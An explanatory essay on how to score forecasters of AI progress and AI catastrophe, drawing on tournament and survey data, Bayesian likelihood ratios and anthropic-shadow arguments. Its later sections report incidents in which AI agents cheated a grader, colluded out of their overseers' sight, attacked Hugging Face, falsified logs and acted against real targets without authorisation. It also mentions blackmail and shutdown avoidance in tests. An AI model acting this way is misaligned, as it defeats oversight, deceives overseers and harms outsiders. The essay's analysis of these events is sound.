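The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who started out thinking the two groups were equally likely to have the better view of AI progress would end up 98% sure that the experts did.

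That is far too confident, because multiplying is valid only if each result would have been just as surprising to someone who already knew the others. All four were surprising because language models improved much faster than most people expected. Anyone who had learned the MATH score in advance would have raised their forecasts for MMLU and the Olympiad too.

A rough model shows how quickly the later results become weaker evidence. Suppose each of the four outcomes had an 80% chance if AI was about to improve fast, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The experts gave the four outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, which implies they put the chance of fast improvement at about 26%. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% implies about 6%.

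The first surprise favours the experts by 2.5 to 1. But it should also raise the chance of fast improvement to 85% for the experts and 52% for the superforecasters, so both groups now expect more such results. The next surprise therefore favours the experts by only 1.6 to 1, the third by 1.04 to 1, and the last by almost nothing. The combined ratio is about 4.2 to 1, compared with 41 to 1 if the same averages are multiplied as though the results were unrelated.

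A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If AI does well on the other three tests whenever an AI wins Olympiad gold, then the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal. The experts put that chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. A ratio of about 4 should move the listener from even odds to 80% confidence that the experts had the better view.

It also doesn't make the experts good forecasters of AI, since they too thought each of these outcomes unlikely. Someone who had given each of the four a 50% chance would have beaten both groups.

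*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier contest, in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress in this contest too, and by the widest margin. By the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. This suggests that the 2022 result was more than bad luck on one set of questions. But both contests included the MATH test, so their results partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

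All of this concerns AI progress, but the experts' 3% estimate for extinction depends on much more than progress. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much. The median superforecaster who answered put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

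The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070, and still six times with it. Even if the superforecasters accepted that AGI would arrive by then, most of their disagreement with the experts about whether it would kill everyone would remain.

The four results are all about test scores, so they don't justify treating the 65 to 1 ratio as a measure of who is right about extinction. A listener who gave equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would start at 1.7%, and treating the ratio that way would raise the estimate to almost 3%.

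### The AI Digest survey

In a survey for 2025 by the website AI Digest, 421 people made forecasts for one year ahead. Epoch AI describes most of them as early in their careers and already worried about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

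| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
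| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament, but they were made only one year ahead, and the forecasters already knew how fast language models were improving. Even though this group expected rapid progress, it predicted barely half of the AI companies' actual revenue. It also overestimated how much the public would worry.

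Epoch AI compared participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. For forecasts on the five technical tests, the people with short timelines averaged a score of −0.014 and those with longer timelines +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. The people with short timelines had predicted higher test results, but neither high nor low forecasts were consistently more accurate.

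This tie is weaker evidence about skeptics than it may seem, because the survey had very few of them. About 90% of participants expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of the "long timelines" group would count as bold forecasters elsewhere.

Test scores may also fail to settle the argument because people with longer timelines don't necessarily expect low scores. As Epoch AI points out, they may instead think the tests are poor guides to real work. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. If both predict the same score, that score will have a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views.

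The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", which it did. A "high" rating covers models that give meaningful help to people with basic training. This result is more relevant to catastrophic risk than a mathematics score is, but it concerns only what a model could help someone do.

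### LEAP and the newest results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month for three years. Its experts are a broader group than those in the 2022 tournament. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey: 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy institutes. So did 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

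So far, forecasters have again erred mostly by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares panel forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a panelist who writes about AGI, had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best system had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

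The largest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The experts had correctly thought this more likely than not, but Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

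Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Company heads have an obvious interest in promising fast progress, but their forecasts in this period were still more accurate than those of most disinterested people. Skeptics did better on the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

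The superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how important the same people thought AI would be by 2040 when asked in mid-2025 and again nine months later. On a ten-level scale, experts moved up by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39, which closed most of the gap between them.

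Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some questions. They predict that by 2028 an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts predict 2030. Forecasters who respond to evidence should change their views in this way, and the change means that the tournament's 2022 figures no longer reflect what superforecasters believe about AI progress.

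These forecasts may still be too slow. In the same survey, both groups predicted that the longest such task at the end of 2026 would take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR had already measured an AI at three hours and six minutes.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* reported that LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% on a similar question in 2022, and AI progress over the next four years was faster than they expected. The drop is probably due more to a change in who counts as an expert than to anyone becoming less worried, since LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers.

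The panel's estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by that year. News of fast progress should therefore raise these experts' estimates considerably, but even if the fast scenario were fully confirmed, the median expert would still think the disaster probably won't happen.

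The institute now also collects forecasts from language models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. In July, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of short-range forecasting, so the models' estimates deserve some attention. But because the models share so much training text, their four forecasts are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

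### What would change people's minds

After the tournament, the institute studied the disagreement more closely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI catastrophe and 11 who doubted it. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

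The worried group's median estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun getting attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing.

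Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues took a typical pair of participants, one from each group, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, learning the answer would narrow that gap by only 5%, to about 21.5 points.

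They illustrate a fairly informative question with two imaginary participants. The worried one starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The skeptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming event, which would raise the estimate to 3.4%. If that event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 0.4%. In each case the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, balance out, as Yudkowsky's law requires.

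Both people in this illustration would be responding to evidence, unlike the rock. For the skeptic, the alarming event has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of danger. That is a substantial update, but it leaves the skeptic's probability at only 3.4% because it started so low.

The questions that dominate public argument, such as near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, turned out to be poor cruxes because they hardly distinguished the two groups. This is another reason why the experts' lead on MATH and the Olympiad is weak evidence about catastrophe. Demonstrations of AI seeking power or new lethal technologies would have moved skeptics most, while developments in research on keeping AI under control would have moved the worried group most. Whether their own peers would change their minds was also highly informative for each group.

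The groups also agreed on more than their risk forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. For the next thousand years, the median skeptic put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the median worried participant put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

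Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. Skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought humanity's prospects would be grim once AI was much more capable than people. A few months of AI news can't test either assumption very well.

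### Scoring people by what others predict

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' forecasts got the best scores.

People with high reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, but among the five with the best scores it was 0.24%. Among superforecasters, it was 0.38% overall and 0.088% for the 16 with the best scores. If the scores measured good judgment about the distant future, this would be evidence for the skeptics.

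Skill at predicting other people's forecasts may be a sign of good judgment. Hadshar notes that people who have it also tend to do better on short-range questions, and someone who knows what the other side believes has probably listened to its arguments. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Any who were more confident because they thought others agreed with them should have been less so.

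But the score doesn't depend on what happens to humanity. Suppose the group's median estimate is 0.4% and one participant has strong evidence that the true figure is 20%. If the others haven't seen that evidence, 0.4% is still the best prediction of their forecasts, and it would earn the participant the same reward whether or not the danger was real.

Participants in the tournament could report 20% as their own view and 0.4% as their prediction of everyone else's, so the method didn't force anybody to hide a worry. The bias arises when readers give extra weight to those who best predicted the group's median. People tend to assume that others think similarly, so those whose own opinion is close to the median will predict it well without special insight. This weighting therefore pulls the result towards what most of the group already believed, and a lone warner or skeptic will usually lose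 influence.

The tournament's results fit this explanation. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts predicted what experts would say about equally well. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. AIgazine reported that experts were "putting 23% odds" on rapid progress. But if every expert was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even though none of them thought a majority might choose it. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's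 *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, the institute corrected its description of the results.

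## Whether a record on AI catastrophe can be measured

Forecasts of AI catastrophe may take decades to resolve. Until then, the only results are years without a catastrophe, which are much weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### What safe years can show

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and a warner puts it at 1%. Although the warner's estimate is ten times as high, both expect the next decade to pass safely. The skeptic gives ten safe years a chance of 0.999^10, or 99.0%, and the warner gives them 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Ten safe years would therefore favour the skeptic by a likelihood ratio of 1.09.

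| Years without a catastrophe | Chance at 0.1% a year | Chance at 1% a year | Ratio in favour of the skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 1.09 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| 330 | 71.9% | 3.6% | 20 |

A listener who started out trusting both equally would be 52% confident in the skeptic after ten safe years and 61% confident after fifty.

A bold forecast with a near date is much easier to test. A warner who gives a 95% chance of catastrophe within the decade gives only a 5% chance of ten safe years, so ten safe years would favour the skeptic by about 20 to 1. They would also favour a warner who said 1% a year over the one who said 95%, by about 18 to 1, so the failure of the bold forecast shouldn't count against warners in general.

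Most recorded disagreements are closer to the first kind. At the end of the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which brought worried and skeptical forecasters together, the worried group's median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio will favour the skeptics by 99.88 to 80, or 1.25 to 1. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.38%, so the ratio will be 1.03 to 1.

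Many warners also expect the risk to rise as systems become more capable. A warner might give a catastrophe a 2% chance in the next ten years and 40% in the ten after that. If a skeptic gives it 1% in the first decade, ten safe years will favour the skeptic by only 1.01 to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and years in which nobody builds a superintelligent AI are no evidence against that claim. They would have to specify which systems count as "it" before anyone could start counting safe years.

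### Extinction and the anthropic shadow

If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could score forecasts of it, but extinction would leave nobody to score them. Suppose the warner's forecast of a 1% chance of extinction each year is exactly right. Humanity then has about a 90% chance of surviving a decade, and if it does, the skeptic gets a slightly better score than the warner. Forecasters who cared only about their scores would therefore put the chance of extinction at zero, whatever they believed.

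*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the stronger claim that this gap distorts the evidence itself. It concludes that anyone who relies on historical frequencies will systematically underestimate risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because people can't find in their own past any event that would have prevented them from existing. The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to prophets of doom. People notice that a prophet was wrong only if they survive, so on this view a long list of failed prophecies shouldn't comfort anyone. If that were right, safe years would be no evidence at all about extinction.

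Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should judge by the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter whether they could have had different evidence. The argument uses a simplified example from the original paper. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Ćirković and colleagues set *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%. In a history that life survives, the chance of an eruption before any given generation is:

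*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 1/11

Survivors will therefore tend to find an eruption in about one generation out of eleven, though the true rate is 5.5 times as high. This does not necessarily mean that they should multiply whatever frequency they find by 5.5.

But that leaves out how unlikely they were to survive at the higher rate. Suppose survivors look back over eleven generations, find one eruption, and compare two possible true rates, 1/2 and 1/11 per generation.

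| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1/2 | Chance if the rate is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The anthropic shadow, which appears in the second row, is a real effect, but the first row outweighs it. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 equals the ratio from one head in eleven coin tosses, where nobody's survival depends on the result.

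Thomas thinks the analogy with survivorship bias misleads people. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten centenarians whether or not the diet worked. Picking ten young people on the diet at random and finding that all of them reached 100 would be good evidence for it. Humanity's survival needn't resemble the first case. Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen humanity die out. The Martian and an Earthling know the same facts about past eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk.

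Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the step about how much people can learn from the bare fact that they exist. If the reply succeeds, ten safe years favour the 0.1% forecaster by 1.09 to 1, even when the danger is extinction. The ratio is small only because both forecasters expected those years to be safe. The scoring problem remains, because a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction still gets no credit.

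### How much weight a thin record deserves

Catastrophe itself provides little evidence for scoring a source, so a listener may look at the source's record on other dangers. Suppose a source warned about three of four real dangers and one of six harmless cases. Its hit rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 17%, so its warnings have a raw likelihood ratio of 4.5.

Ten cases are too few to take that figure at face value. A source that assigned four warnings at random among these ten cases would catch at least three of the four dangers about 12% of the time. If twenty commentators each did this, at least one would have a record this good 92% of the time, and admirers would probably cite that record.

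The usual remedy is to add imaginary cases before calculating each rate. Statisticians describe them with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which works as if the source had already given *a* warnings and *b* dismissals:

estimated rate = (warnings + *a*) ÷ (cases + *a* + *b*)

Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, while Beta(5, 5) treats rates near 50% as more likely. The table applies each prior separately to the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and starts from a 5% chance of danger.

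| Prior | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio for a warning | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 17% | 4.5 | 19% | 1.6% |
| Uniform | 67% | 25% | 2.7 | 12% | 2.3% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 57% | 38% | 1.5 | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Both priors start the two rates at 50%, so a source with no record has a ratio of 1, but it takes more evidence to move the ratio away from 1 under Beta(5, 5) than under the uniform prior. The uniform prior is reasonable for a listener who knows nothing about such sources, and Beta(5, 5) suits a listener who thinks most commentators can barely tell real dangers from harmless cases. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the ratios would be 4.2 and 3.3, so the choice of prior would matter much less.

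Reclassifying one disputed case can change the likelihood ratio as much as changing the prior. If the false alarm was in fact a real danger, the record becomes warnings about four of five dangers and none of five harmless cases, and the raw ratio is infinite. If one of the three hits was in fact harmless, the raw ratio falls to 2.3. For the same two changes, the ratios are 5 and 1.8 with the uniform prior, and 1.8 and 1.3 with Beta(5, 5). Such disputes are common, partly because a warning can look like a false alarm when people heeded it and prevented the harm.

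A good record on other dangers might also be irrelevant to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine a forecaster who excels at predicting elections and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the alien prediction, and AI catastrophe may be about as far from the questions forecasters have practised on as an alien landing is from an election. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk.

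Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only 1% of events, and even on those their average scores are so close that luck can easily hide the difference. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

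These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Only the thousand or so with a true chance below 1% would matter. Exaggeration would be even easier to detect in someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that were really one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen is only about 5%. So a long enough list of rare events could show that a forecaster tends to exaggerate small risks, but not whether that forecaster exaggerates the risk from AI.

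### Smaller failures as tests

AI systems already deceive people, exploit flaws in how they are graded and act outside their instructions, often enough that forecasters can predict and count these failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

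Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. They had already found a way to work out the answers. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could keep it from detecting their cheating.

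Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of those runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as counting 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no resulting harm and said the test conditions did not reflect how customers use the model.

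Both incidents are strong evidence that capable AI agents will sometimes pursue a goal by means nobody authorised. How much they support a warner over a skeptic depends on how likely each thought such events were beforehand, and very few people on either side had published dated probabilities for them.

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues is the clearest exception. In spring 2023, both groups gave probabilities for more than thirty possible events by 2030, including these five.

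| Event by 2030 | Worried median | Skeptical median | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of misalignment" (an AI with goals its makers did not intend) | 40% | 1% | 40 to 1 for the worried group | 1.7 to 1 for the skeptics |
| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the worried group | 1.3 to 1 for the skeptics |
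| "IC demonstration" (an AI seeks resources or avoids shutdown because this helps with almost any goal) | 65% | 14% | 4.6 to 1 for the worried group | 2.5 to 1 for the skeptics |
| "Escalating warning shots" (two AI disasters with large and rising death tolls) | 5% | 0.25% | 20 to 1 for the worried group | 1.05 to 1 for the skeptics |
| "AI solving novel math problems" | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 for the skeptics | 1.1 to 1 for the worried group |

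These short descriptions summarize detailed conditions, which a grader would have to apply before counting the 2026 incidents as a yes to any question. The grader would also have to check whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution meets the conditions for the last row. If it does, it favours the skeptics, who expected more from AI on this question than the worried group did.

A 40 to 1 ratio would strongly favour the worried group as forecasters of AI misbehaviour, but a listener would learn much less from it about catastrophe, because even the answers to the study's best questions would hardly narrow the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is partly because people picture different events when they imagine the same answer. When asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a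 skeptic may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the definition.

Readers of Cotra's post disagreed in much the same way. One asked why OpenAI had not unplugged the test computers from the internet. Another thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody can score that claim, because there is no agreed scale for how close an incident is to takeover.

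Cotra, a warner, had expected something much milder. Cotra's post lists five mistaken assumptions, including that only a few agents had escaped, each on its own, and that they wanted to steal the answers, so Cotra gets no credit for foreseeing the details. A warner who had given such an attack a 5% chance would still earn a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 over a skeptic who had given it 0.5%, but neither Cotra nor the skeptics had published a probability.

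Cotra now expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The forecast's date is useful, but it has no percentage, and it concerns what agents could do, which outsiders may be unable to check if no agent tries. Cotra also warns that future agents may hide their tracks better, so there might be no clear sign. If none has appeared by March, a listener should still believe the forecast a little less, unless such an operation would be impossible to detect.

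### Whether either side can be proved wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. The three have a stake in the dispute because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say critics tell them its work will destroy the world. Their main complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs trained by present methods to have alien goals, and give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

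Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Treating bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence can be consistent. Suppose an AI with alien goals behaves well 99% of the time and a harmless one 99.9% of the time. One bad act then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of alien goals, and one good act a ratio of 0.99. But good acts still count for something, and a million of them would be overwhelming evidence that the AI is harmless if they were independent. They aren't independent if training to seem friendly produced them all, so the dispute is about how much that training hides.

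Barnett and colleagues also argue that the behaviour on the list is human rather than alien, since people blackmail and cheat too. They think the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems, such as gaming the grading. The Hugging Face attack partly fits this view. It grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test, and Cotra describes agents pressuring one another into sacrifices "in a very human way". But a reader of their essay points out that goals can be dangerous without being alien.

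The attack fits less well with Barnett and colleagues' claim that developers make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first serious failure to correct it. Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control only in some circumstances, as a large company like Microsoft can. If they are right, the number of unauthorised actions per thousand test runs should fall as developers correct each generation of models, and they could forecast by how much.

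Defenders of the warners reply that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in a test, critics call the test artificial. The first point may be true, but listeners would then have only an argument to assess, with no track record. The second point is a fair complaint, and critics could address it by saying in advance which test they would accept.

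Warners also reply that skeptics rarely commit to forecasts either. A skeptic who says that engineers will fix problems as they arise, without saying which problems or by when, is about as hard to refute as Yudkowsky and Soares. A forecast can test two theories against each other only if they predict different things. Some warners predicted rapid progress towards general-purpose AI agents, which tested their view against the view that AI would stall, but not against the view of skeptics who expected the same progress and no disaster.

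Betting is one way to commit to a prediction. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues offers to bet up to $10,000 against rapid AI progress. Bets on catastrophe are harder to arrange because a warner who wins may be unable to collect. The skeptic can pay first, and the warner can repay the money with a premium if the world survives. But for a 10% risk over ten years, the fair premium is only 11% on top of interest, and at 4% a year the interest alone is 48%. A small disagreement about interest rates or the chance of default could therefore hide the whole disagreement about AI.

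Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, but they think the probabilities are far too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can support a probability with similar past cases, a trusted model or personal judgment. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases or trusted models, which leaves only judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification before it restricts their freedom, and that such numbers don't provide one.

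This is a good reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. But a government without a number still has to decide, and its decision will imply a range of probabilities. If a precaution would prevent a loss 1,000 times as great as its cost, turning it down makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader of their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in that claim either.

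They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. Many skeptics and warners could agree on some of these policies without agreeing on the probability. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. The larger and more expensive a restriction is, the more the decision to adopt it depends on the probability, which nobody can measure.

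### What a usable register would need

A register of forecasts could at least give future listeners a better record than they have now. Each question would need fixed wording, a date and a written rule for deciding the answer, and the two camps would have to disagree about that answer. The table shows how many unrelated questions it would take, on average, for the answers to favour the worried forecasters by 20 to 1 if their probabilities were exactly right.

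| Worried forecast | Skeptical forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | About 20 |
| 3% | 1% | About 230 |
| 30% | 28% | About 3,100 |

Real questions about AI would overlap, as the tournament's questions about test scores did, so a register would need more questions than these. Choosing good ones takes work. Rosenberg and colleagues, with their participants, came up with about 250 ideas and turned fewer than 40 into forecasting questions. They ranked these partly by "value of discrimination", a measure of how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. It is negative if the answer would probably move them further apart.

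Participants from both camps should give their probabilities before seeing anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that later forecasters could anchor on the 2022 tournament's published medians and agree more closely without having learned anything. The organisers should also name the prominent skeptics and warners who decline to take part, because people who don't give a forecast avoid the risk of getting it wrong.

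The register should include safe cases as well as alarms. It could list every AI model that the major companies release in a given year and ask each participant to predict which will cause a serious incident within twelve months. This would fill in both columns of the table that meteorologists used to grade Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts. But if only two of forty models proved dangerous, it would take years to collect enough dangerous cases for anyone's hit rate to mean much. The register would also need to record precautions, so that a grader could set aside cases where someone acted on a warning.

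Graders should not know who made each forecast, and two of them should judge each answer separately. They would also need access to the facts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results.

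The Hugging Face investigation shows how much depends on that access. Three outsiders had six days at OpenAI and did not discover until the fifth that agents had been trying to falsify their logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. An investigation two days shorter could have missed this, and a grader who relied on the logs alone might have given a wrong answer. Experts who can do this work often have public views about AI risk, as Cotra does, so the register would also need graders with no such views.

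Participants should also state in advance how much each answer would change their estimate of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If one does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if none does, she will lower it to 15.7%. If no AI has done this by 2030 and Alice still says 20%, anyone with the register can ask her why, even though nobody can check then whether 20% was the right figure.
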